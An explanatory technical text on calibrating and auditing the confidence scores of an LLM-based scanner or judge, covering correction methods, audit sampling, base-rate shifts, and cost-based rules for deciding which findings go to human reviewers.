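Temperature scaling keeps only the slope, written as $1/T$, and sets $b$ to zero. A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5 and one below 1 pushes them away, but no temperature can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. According to *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), Platt scaling began as a correction for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and temperature scaling came later, when researchers found that modern neural networks were typically overconfident.

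The best fits to the batch are $a = 0.68$ and $b = -0.29$ for Platt scaling and $T = 1.78$ for temperature scaling.

| Stated confidence | Band average | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Platt scaling does well because the batch's errors happen to follow a curve it can fit. It could not correct a scanner that was overconfident at 0.95 and 0.60 but accurate at 0.80. Temperature scaling lowers the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.105 to about 0.03, but it miscalibrates the one band that was accurate, because any temperature that lowers the high scores also raises the low ones.

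Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The algorithm groups findings with the same score, orders the groups by score, and computes each group's accuracy. Wherever a group is more accurate than the next one up, it merges the two and gives both their pooled accuracy, repeating until no such pair is left. The batch has no such pair, so the result is the same as the band averages. If 140 of the 200 findings at 0.60 had been true, their accuracy of 0.70 would exceed the 0.65 of the band above, and the algorithm would give both bands 335/500, or 0.67. Isotonic regression needs more labels than a two-number curve because it is more flexible. With few labels, the top group may contain only a handful of findings that all happen to be true, and the method then gives a confidence of 1 to every new finding with a score that high.

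None of these methods makes the scanner better at separating true findings from false ones. Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling both preserve the order of the scores. Isotonic regression can make different scores equal but never reverses their order, and the same is true of band averages as long as accuracy rises from band to band.

The choice of correction method matters little when labels are plentiful and come from the same task as the new findings. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) within 0.01 to 0.03 of each other for Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, though temperature scaling was generally ineffective. On mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports substantial improvements with as few as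 50 labelled examples. Correction can add error when there is little to correct. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the ECE of one model's stated confidence from 0.322 to 0.038 on one dataset but raised it from 0.014 to 0.019 on another.

An operator has to test a correction on findings that were not used to fit it. The corrected batch has an ECE of zero only because the same 1,000 findings were used to fit the correction and to test it. On another 1,000 findings from the same source, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03.

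### Corrections borrowed from another task

Li and colleagues fitted temperature-scaling corrections to JEV's probabilities on three benchmarks. The table gives the results on new items from the same benchmark, and the last column shows how each temperature changes a score of 0.95.

| Benchmark | Labels used to fit | Temperature | NLL before | NLL after | 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 32 | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 | 0.66 |
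| JudgeBench | 32 | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| RewardBench | 64 | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.99 |

With 32 or 64 labels, a few unusual items can greatly change the fitted temperature, which may explain why two of the three corrections did harm even on their own benchmarks. The temperatures also differ so much that using one benchmark's temperature on another would be risky. Applying HaluEval's temperature to RewardBench would turn scores of 0.95 into 0.66 on a task where JEV is right more than 90% of the time.

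In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested borrowing a correction from another task. Eight small open-weight judges stated a confidence for answers on eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. The researchers fitted each correction on 24 labelled items from one task and applied it to another, which gave 448 transfers. They also fitted corrections on 16 labels from the new task.

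| Correction | Source of the labels | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

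Temperature scaling did best here, although it was the weakest method in the code-revision results. It adjusts only one number, so it is less able to fit the peculiarities of the first task or of a small sample. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope fell to almost zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the same score.

The raw scores in this experiment had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would give. The best correction lowered it to 0.243, so much of the gain may come from pulling extreme scores towards the middle, which would help almost any badly overconfident judge. Afrin and Shihab also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose raw Brier score was 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task raised it by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task lowered it by 0.052. This is only one judge, but the result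 suggests that corrections fitted on other tasks become less useful as the raw scores improve.

Correcting scores can also make decisions worse if the operator keeps the old cut-off. Afrin and Shihab simulated a rule that accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.5. Platt scaling moved many scores below 0.5, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%. The average penalty per decision rose from 0.51 to 0.73, on a scale where declining to decide carries a penalty of 0.5.

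### Errors that nobody checks

Suppose the operator reports the 400 findings at 0.95, drops the 100 at 0.30 and escalates the 500 at 0.80 and 0.60. Reviewers find that 295 of the 500 are true. The operator now has good labels for those two bands and can correct both. But no one has checked the reported findings, 60 of which are false, or the dropped ones, 30 of which are true. Accuracy among the checked findings is 59%, compared with 66.5% for the whole batch.

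Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. It arises whenever the findings that people check differ from the ones they don't. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't help, because findings scored 0.95 would still have no labels.

The operator could fit a Platt curve to the two checked bands and extend it to the top band. The curve gives 0.83 there, close to the true 0.85, but it would give 0.83 whatever the top band's accuracy was, because it used no labels from that band. Li and colleagues found that on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborately written, JEV was still wrong 12% of the time at scores between 0.95 and 0.99. Only labels from that band could have revealed this error rate.

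Partial feedback can be more misleading than none. Suppose recipients of the 400 reports complain about 12 of the 60 false ones, and the operator counts the other 388 reports as correct. The apparent accuracy is 97%, so the operator would raise a score of 0.95 slightly, although the true accuracy is 85%.

### An audit sample from every route

The remedy is to check some findings at random from every route, including those that the operator would otherwise report or drop unchecked. Each finding needs a known, non-zero chance of selection. The operator can sample the routes at different rates, as long as each checked finding then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If finding $i$ has a chance $\pi_i$ of being checked and $y_i$ is its outcome label, the estimated number of true findings is

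$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{checked}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

A finding with a one-in-four chance of selection therefore stands for four findings. The table shows a typical result for the batch.

| Route | Findings | Checked | Chance of selection | True among checked | Weighted estimate of true findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 85 | 340 |
| Escalate | 500 | 500 | 1 | 295 | 295 |
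| Drop | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 6 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | | 386 | 665 |

The weights raise the estimated accuracy from 62% (386/620) to 66.5%, which is correct. The 120 extra checks also give the operator the first labels for the top and bottom bands. These checks are only a sample, so the estimate of 60 false reports has a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 84.

The findings to audit have to be chosen at random. A reviewer who picks the reports that look doubtful will find more errors per hour, but nobody will know what share of all errors those are. It is also better if reviewers can't tell audit findings from escalated ones, since they may read a finding less critically when they know the system was confident about it.

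The size of the audit depends on how rare the errors are. If a share $r$ of the reports is wrong, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one error with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when the error rate is 2%, the operator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 149$$

If 2% of reports contain errors, a random sample of 50 will include none of them 36% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one error requires 149 checks, or 124 if the reports come from a batch of 400 that contains eight errors. If 149 random checks turn up no errors, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 2%.

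Detecting an error takes far fewer checks than measuring the error rate. One error in 149 checks is compatible with any rate from almost zero to about 3.7%. The operator would need about 750 checks to estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, and about 3,000 to estimate it to within half a point.

### What counts as an outcome

So far the outcome labels have been correct by assumption, but reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, a band with true accuracy $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of

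$$a_{\text{seen}} = s\,a + (1-c)(1-a)$$

Suppose findings scored at 0.95 are perfectly calibrated, and the reviewer is right 95% of the time about both true and false findings. The apparent accuracy would be 0.905. The operator would think the scores were too high and lower them by 0.045, although half of the apparent errors would be true findings that the reviewer rejected by mistake. High scores are the most vulnerable to this because they have few real errors, so mistaken rejections make up a larger share of the apparent ones.

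Label errors can change which judge looks better calibrated. Li and colleagues checked 240 HaluEval labels and changed 28. With the corrected labels, JEV's ECE fell from 0.070 to 0.017 and GPT-6's fell from 0.123 to 0.010, so GPT-6 now looked better calibrated than JEV. JEV's accuracy rose to 95.8%. The HaluEval temperature of 4.45 was both fitted and tested on uncorrected labels. If JEV is right about 96% of the time, this temperature probably makes its scores worse, because it turns 0.95 into 0.66.

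That label check also has some verification bias, because it included only 20 of the items on which both judges matched the label. It would usually have missed a wrong label when both judges made the same mistake. The reviewers found no clearly wrong labels among the 20, but the rate among all such items could still be as high as 14%.

Of the 183 items in the check, 36 were judged indecisive because both answers were acceptable, neither was, or nobody could tell. Forcing these items into "true" or "false" makes the score look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the scanner. Keeping them as a third category lets the operator compute the calibration error with and without them.

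Later events can provide more objective labels, such as when a developer fixes the reported flaw or a customer disputes a payment that the system let through. But these labels come late, and some never come. If the system blocks a payment, no customer will dispute it, so the operator may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Automatic checks are faster, though they can measure the wrong thing. Afrin and Shihab could run unit tests on code, but for summaries they had to count an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with a reference text.

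When checking findings requires expertise, an operator can ask a panel of experts to score some of them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a jury of three language models that scored hospital diagnoses more strictly than doctors did. The researchers used 300 expert-panel scores of model diagnoses and 30 of ward diagnoses to fit a separate isotonic regression for each jury member and type of score. The corrected scores matched the panel's on average, but the fitting method guarantees this. Because the correction raised every score and the scale stopped at 5, it also compressed the scores at the top, making it harder to distinguish a good diagnosis from an excellent one.

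### When the base rate changes

A correction can stop working even if the scanner and the reviewers stay the same. Suppose the developers fix most of the common flaws, so that a smaller share of the scanner's findings are true. If true findings still receive the same spread of scores as before, and false ones do too, Bayes' rule gives the new probability. Let $p$ be the corrected score, $\bar a$ the old base rate of true findings and $\bar a'$ the new one:

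$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\bar a'/(1-\bar a')}{\bar a/(1-\bar a)}$$

The base rate in the batch is 0.665. If it fell to 0.40, the odds that each finding is true would fall to about a third of their current value. The four corrected scores of 0.85, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30 would become 0.66, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.13. For the operator who reports the top band unchecked, the share of false reports would rise from 15% to 34%, even if the scanner stayed the same.

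The operator needs to know the new base rate, which an audit sample can supply. Another method avoids the labelling by estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores. It starts with a guess, adjusts all the scores with the formula, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Afrin and Shihab found that this worked in simulations where only the base rate had changed. On real transfers between tasks, it worsened the average Brier score by 0.023 and made 49% of transfers worse, because a new task also changes which true and false findings receive high scores. The method therefore suits a case like the fixed flaws better than a move to a new kind of transcript.

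### After a change of model or prompt

Small changes to a system can change its scores. Li and colleagues asked JEV the same questions in two formats, as a choice between two labels and as a yes-or-no question. The probabilities differed by 0.055 on average, enough to move some findings across a cut-off. Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same when individual verdicts change. Between two rounds of testing, seven of JEV's 350 JudgeBench verdicts changed, but the number correct changed by only one because most of the changes cancelled out.

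Watching the scores for drift requires no labels. A sudden rise in average confidence is a good reason to investigate, but calibration can't be judged from stable scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two situations in which every score is identical, but a quarter of the findings are true in one and three quarters are true in the other. Any method that uses only the scores must give the same estimate of the share that are true in both situations, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

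An operator can prepare for a planned change by keeping a set of labelled transcripts and running the new version on them before it goes live. The set should include transcripts that the old version did not flag, because the new version may raise different findings. After the change, the operator has to rely on the audit sample to detect a drop in accuracy. About 115 random checks from the top band give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its accuracy from 0.85 to 0.75, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

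If the labels show a problem, it is better to use them to refit the correction than to try to prove formally that the old one has failed. Afrin and Shihab built a test that compares accuracy and average confidence on the old and new data. It never rejected a correction that was good enough, but with 1,024 labels from each dataset it caught only 13% of the bad ones.

### Estimating an overall rate with an imperfect judge

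Sometimes the operator needs only the share of findings in a batch that are true, not a probability for each one. A second model could check all 1,000 findings cheaply, but counting the ones it accepts gives a biased estimate of that share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct the count.

Let $\theta$ be the true share, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. Like a fallible reviewer, the judge accepts a share $s$ of the true findings and a share $1-c$ of the false ones. The share $f$ that it accepts overall is therefore

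$$f = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta) = (1-c) + J\theta, \qquad J = s + c - 1$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{f - (1-c)}{J}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. On average, it accepts 598.5 of the 665 true findings in the batch and 100.5 of the 335 false ones, or 69.9% of all findings. The formula corrects this to (0.699 − 0.3)/0.6, or 66.5%. With this judge, the raw count is too high when fewer than 75% of findings are true and too low when more than 75% are.

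The operator must estimate $s$ and $c$ from findings that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With $n$ judged findings, $m_T$ labelled true findings and $m_F$ labelled false ones, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_T} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_F}\right]$$

With 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval for the batch is 66.5% plus or minus 9.5 points. If people had instead labelled 200 random findings from the batch and ignored the judge, the interval would be plus or minus 6.5 points. Even if the judge ran on a million more findings, the first interval would still be wider, because most of its uncertainty comes from the labels.

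Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and the true share must not be too close to 0 or 1. If both are 0.90, the true share must be between 17% and 83%. In a 2026 conference poster, they used human votes between chatbot answers to check whether current judges met these conditions. None did yet, although the stronger judges were closer.

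Unlike a plain human sample, the correction still works if the labelled findings have a different base rate from the new ones, so an operator can reuse an old set of labels or one that deliberately includes many false findings. This depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that they often don't. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the denominator of the formula, $J$, was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

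A value of 0.09 means the judge could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the estimates. In the biology comparisons, one estimate that used a single set of labels for both models ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator separately for each model before sharing labels, which reduces the saving.

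### Checking a random part of the batch

If the operator can draw a random sample from the batch itself, there is no need to assume anything about the judge's error rates. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design. A model rates all $N$ findings, and people then check a random subset with known chances of selection. Let $m_i$ be the model's prediction for finding $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be 1 if a person checks it and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

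$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - m_i)\right]$$

The first term is the model's average confidence, and the second corrects it by the weighted average error in the sample. In the batch, the average confidence is 0.77. If people check 200 random findings and accuracy is 0.105 below confidence on average, the estimated accuracy of the batch is 0.77 − 0.105 = 0.665. A bad model makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the operator set the selection probabilities and knows them exactly.

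Kim then asks how many human checks the model can save. Let $n^*$ be the number of checks that would give the desired precision without the model, and $R^2$ the share of the variation in human verdicts that the model's ratings explain. The number of checks needed is

$$n = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}$$

For $n^* = 200$ and $R^2 = 0.7$, people need to check 65 items if the model rates 2,000, and about 93 if it rates only 400. The number of checks can't fall below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here, however many items the model rates.

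The batch's scores explain about 15% of the variation in outcomes (a resolution of 0.033 divided by a variance of 0.223), far below an $R^2$ of 0.7. With 1,000 findings, they would reduce a target of 200 checks only to 176. Calibrating the scores would not help much, because the limit is how well they separate true findings from false ones.

Concentrating human checks where the model is weak further reduces the number needed. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where the model explains 80% of the variation in the first and 30% in the second. The best design checks 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 checks for the same precision, so the gain over a simple random sample is small. A badly chosen split, with 150 items from the first group and 45 from the second, would take 195.

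A test on real judgements also showed a modest gain. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for closely related estimators and applies it to R-Judge, a benchmark on which the model judge's raw estimate was off by about 13 points. Combining the judge with human labels removed the bias and made the intervals 16% to 20% narrower than with human labels alone, roughly equivalent to having 40% to 55% more labels. Using the judge's confidence to choose which items people should label worked no better than dividing the items by application area.

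The operator needs a value for $R^2$ to plan the sample, and usually estimates it from a small pilot. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 checks in the first example give the precision of about 126 human checks instead of the intended 200. Kim therefore suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

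## When should a finding go to a person rather than be reported?

A corrected score gives the probability that a finding is true. To decide what to do with the finding, the operator also needs to know how much harm each mistake would do. A false report might waste a developer's afternoon, while a missed security flaw might let an attacker in. A review also takes an expert's time, even when it changes nothing.

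### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an item. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount $c$ for a refusal. The system should answer when its chance of being wrong is below $c$ and refuse otherwise.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give the rule for yes-or-no questions in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. If the penalty $c$ for refusing to answer is 0.2, the system answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. They assume that $c$ is below 0.5. The likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time, so refusing would never be worth a larger penalty.

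Reporting and dropping a finding are like the two answers, and escalating it is like refusing, but a false report and a miss rarely cost the same. Let $p$ be the probability that the finding is true, $F$ the cost of a false report, $M$ the cost of a miss and $R$ the price of a review. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs of the three routes are

$$\text{report: } (1-p)F \qquad \text{drop: } pM \qquad \text{escalate: } R$$

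Reporting is at least as cheap as escalating when $(1-p)F \le R$, and dropping is at least as cheap when $pM \le R$. This gives the two cut-offs:

$$p_{\text{report}} = 1 - \frac{R}{F}, \qquad p_{\text{drop}} = \frac{R}{M}$$

Suppose a false report costs $5, a miss costs $20 and a review costs $1. The operator should report findings with a confidence of 0.80 or more, drop those at 0.05 or less, and send the rest to a person. The thresholds would be the same in hours, because only the ratios matter.

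If the cost of a review rose, the cut-offs would move towards each other and meet at 0.20 when the cost reached 4. At any higher cost, no finding would be worth reviewing, and the operator should report everything above 0.20 and drop the rest.

### The rule applied to the batch

In the batch of 1,000 findings, the raw scores are overconfident. An operator who applies this rule to them reports the findings scored 0.95 and 0.80 and escalates those scored 0.60 and 0.30. The corrected scores for these four bands are 0.85, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.30, so only the top band reaches the reporting cut-off.

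| Policy | Reported unchecked | False reports | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 1,000 | 335 | 0 | 1,675 |
| Two cut-offs, raw scores | 700 | 165 | 300 | 1,125 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two cut-offs, corrected scores | 400 | 60 | 600 | 900 |

Correcting the scores doubles the number of reviews but lowers the total cost by 225. The 300 extra reviews cost 300 and prevent 105 false reports, which would have cost 525. Reviewing everything would have cost less than using the raw scores to decide what to review.

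The operator's policy would have cost 700 instead of 1,125 if the raw scores had been right. Each finding scored 0.80 actually costs 1.75 to report, although that score is exactly at the cut-off, where reporting and reviewing seem to cost the same.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of refusals changes with the cut-off. In the batch, the operator can expect each review of a finding with a corrected score of 0.65 to remove 0.35 false reports on average, or 105 across the band. Using the raw score of 0.80, the operator would have expected to remove only 60.

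The scores need to be accurate mainly near the cut-offs. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that once a probability is known to be above the upper cut-off, its exact value doesn't affect the decision. An operator who can collect only a few outcome labels should therefore collect most of them near the cut-offs, while still sampling every route.

Costs are often harder to estimate than probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids estimating them by limiting the share of each class that the system may refuse to classify and choosing the two cut-offs to fit those limits. But a rough estimate is often enough. In the batch, the operator should report only the top band whenever a review costs between 15% and 35% as much as a false report, so an estimate of 20% could be quite wrong without changing where any finding goes.

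### When the reviewer makes mistakes

A reviewer may reject a true finding, which the operator then drops, or accept a false one, which the operator then reports. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ (no longer Chow's cost of refusing), the expected cost of escalating becomes

$$R + p(1-s)M + (1-p)(1-c)F$$

Setting this equal to the cost of reporting and then to the cost of dropping gives new cut-offs:

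$$p_{\text{report}} = \frac{cF - R}{cF + (1-s)M}, \qquad p_{\text{drop}} = \frac{R + (1-c)F}{sM + (1-c)F}$$

If the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the reporting cut-off is 3.5/6.5, or about 0.54, and the dropping cut-off is 1.5/18.5, or about 0.08. The reviewer's mistakes narrow the range of findings worth escalating, mostly by lowering the reporting cut-off.

| Corrected score | Report | Drop | Perfect review | Review with 0.9 sensitivity and specificity |
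|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 17.00 | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| 0.65 | 1.75 | 13.00 | 1.00 | 2.48 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.30 | 3.50 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

Having this person review findings at 0.65 confidence costs more than reporting them without review. Of 100 such findings, the reviewer correctly rejects 31.5 of the 35 false ones on average, which saves 157.5. But the reviewer also rejects 6.5 of the 65 true ones, which costs 130, and the reviews themselves cost 100, so the net loss is 72.5. Most findings in this band are true, so the reviewer has many chances to reject a true one, which costs more than reporting a false one.

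An operator who kept the old cut-off of 0.80 would escalate 600 findings, and the batch would cost 1,687.5, slightly more than the 1,675 for reporting everything unchecked. With the new cut-offs, the operator escalates only the 300 findings at 0.50 and 0.30, for a total of 1,470. Using the raw scores and assuming a perfect reviewer gave the same routes, but only because the two mistakes happen to cancel out here, which an operator can't count on.

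Even a free review can do harm if the reviewer's verdict is final. With $R = 0$, the reporting cut-off is 0.69, so the operator should still report the top band without review. If the reviewer rejects a finding with a corrected score of 0.85, the finding still has a 39% chance of being true by Bayes' rule. At these costs, reporting a finding is cheaper than dropping it whenever its chance of being true is above 20%, so the operator should report this one despite the rejection. Combining the verdict with the score avoids the harm, but paying for a review that can't change the decision still wastes money.

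If a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 0.625 for any finding to be worth escalating at these costs. The 0.9 in this example is an assumption, and reviewers' measured accuracy varies by field.

### Severity changes both cut-offs

So far every finding has had the same costs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of refusing varies from item to item. An operator can do much the same by giving each level of severity its own $F$ and $M$. In the table, the cost of a review stays at 1. The operator drops a finding that scores at or below the first number in each pair and reports one that scores at or above the second.

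| Severity | Cost of a false report | Cost of a miss | Cut-offs, perfect reviewer | Cut-offs, reviewer at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 20 | 0.05 and 0.80 | 0.08 and 0.54 |
| Grave | 20 | 200 | 0.005 and 0.95 | 0.016 and 0.45 |

If a finding has a corrected score of 0.30 and is trivial, the operator should drop it, because dropping it has an expected loss of 0.6 and reviewing it has a loss of 1. If it is ordinary or grave, the operator should send it to a reviewer. At a score of 0.03, the operator should drop an ordinary finding but still escalate a grave one. This only works if the scanner gives severity and confidence separately.

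In the grave row, a finding needs a score of 0.95 before the operator reports it unchecked if the reviewer is perfect, but only 0.45 if the reviewer is fallible. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a grave finding causes a loss of 200, so reporting without review is safer at moderately high scores.

A better solution may be to drop a grave finding only if a second reviewer also rejects it. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, their joint sensitivity would be 0.99 and their joint specificity 0.81. Even if both reviewed every finding, for a total review burden of 2, the reporting cut-off would rise to 0.78, so more of the grave findings would get a useful check. Two people with the same training probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

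### Learning when a person would do better

Using a single sensitivity and specificity for the reviewer also ignores that a person may be excellent at some kinds of findings and poor at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a system that detects melanoma. The system is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment and has low confidence in these cases, so Chow's rule would pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system should decide these cases itself.

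They call their alternative learning to defer. Training penalises the system for its own errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it hands over. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every item. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if only accuracy matters, the best policy is to defer when

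$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \;\le\; P(\text{the person is right} \mid x)$$

The left side is the system's chance of being right about item $x$. Low confidence lowers this chance but gives no information about the right side.

Suppose half of the 200 findings with a corrected score of 0.50 concern database code, where the reviewer is right 95% of the time, and half concern cryptography, where the reviewer is right 60% of the time. Escalating a database finding costs 1.63 and escalating a cryptography finding costs 6, while reporting either costs 2.50. Escalating all 200 would cost about 763, and reporting them all would cost 500. Escalating the database findings and reporting the cryptography findings would cost about 413.

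Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on data about criminal defendants and patients, using simulated decision-makers. One decision-maker had extra information but made random mistakes on a particular group, such as younger defendants, and was less accurate overall than the model. A model that had learned to defer passed on more cases from the group where the decision-maker was reliable, and together they were more accurate than either the decision-maker or a standard model alone. Two cut-offs on the model's score could not adapt this way, because a score doesn't show which group a case belongs to.

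Mozannar and Sontag also used real human labels, from a set of small photographs that had each been sorted into one of ten categories by about fifty people. They simulated a typical annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. The comparison method trained the classifier by itself, separately estimated the annotator's chance of being right, and chose whichever of the two had the higher estimated chance.

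| Method | Decided by the model | Model's accuracy on those | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Learning to defer | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

These figures imply that the annotator was right on about 91% of the photographs deferred by the comparison method and 93% of those deferred by the new one. Both are below the annotator's average of 95.2%, probably because photographs hard for a model also tend to be hard for people. An operator who measures reviewers on ordinary cases will therefore overestimate how much they help with difficult ones. The experiment also did not count the annotator's time against either method, although learning to defer used more than twice as much of it.

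The advantage was much smaller on a set of tweets that might contain hate speech. With one simulated reviewer, learning to defer reached 92.9% accuracy and separate estimates reached 92.4%. Routing can also make errors less fair. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.23 between the two rates. The simulated reviewer's gap was only 0.03, but combining the two through separate confidence estimates produced a gap of 0.45, which checking each one separately would not have revealed.

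Training a system to defer can also go wrong. The true error count is hard to minimise directly, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute leads to the best policy if the model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited. According to *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), later work showed that with a restricted type of model, this substitute can miss a perfect policy even when one exists. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, cite the further criticism that the method gives miscalibrated estimates of whether the person will be right.

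Many operators can't retrain their language model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a two-stage approach that leaves the model fixed and trains only the part that decides when to defer. Alves and colleagues prefer separate training because a model that has learned to leave certain cases to people will do badly on them if those people are unavailable.

One paper proposes a method that needs only one person's past verdict on each case and lets the cost of an error vary by case. In simulated fraud reviews with nine artificial analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods, while staying within limits on each analyst's time.

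A simple version needs no new training method. The operator sorts past reviews by type of finding, compares the verdicts with later outcomes, and uses a separate sensitivity and specificity for each type in the cut-off formulas. The outcomes must come from something other than the reviewer's own verdict, such as a second expert or a test that reproduces the flaw, or the reviewer will appear perfect.

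### Doubt that another expert can't resolve

Even a skilled, careful reviewer may not settle a case, because other experts would disagree. For example, an agent that reads a file it was never told to avoid might be breaking the rules or using reasonable initiative. If experts are evenly split, the verdict depends mostly on which one reviews the case.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates this kind of doubt from the judge's ignorance of what experts would say. More labels reduce the ignorance but not the disagreement. Let $q$ be the unknown share of experts who would call a finding true, and $y$ the next expert's label. The total uncertainty about $y$, measured by its entropy $H$, has two parts:

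$$H(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(y \mid q)]}_{\text{expert disagreement}} + \underbrace{I(y; q)}_{\text{ignorance of } q}$$

The second term is how much one more label is expected to reveal about $q$. Consider two findings that both have a predicted probability of 0.5, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. For the first, the operator knows nothing about expert opinion and considers every value of $q$ equally likely, so one label is expected to provide 0.28 bits of information. For the second, the operator has evidence equivalent to about 100 evenly split labels, so another label is expected to provide only 0.007 bits. Ranking by total uncertainty would treat the two findings the same, although another opinion is worth paying for only for the first.

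Lail estimates the two parts by treating the language model's prediction as a certain number of expert labels, then adding any real ones. A regression on existing labels determines how many labels the prediction is worth for each item.

He tested the method with GPT-5.6 Terra on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had labelled whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The model predicted how the labels were divided, and each rule then selected a tenth of the pairs for further labelling.

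| Rule for choosing pairs | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

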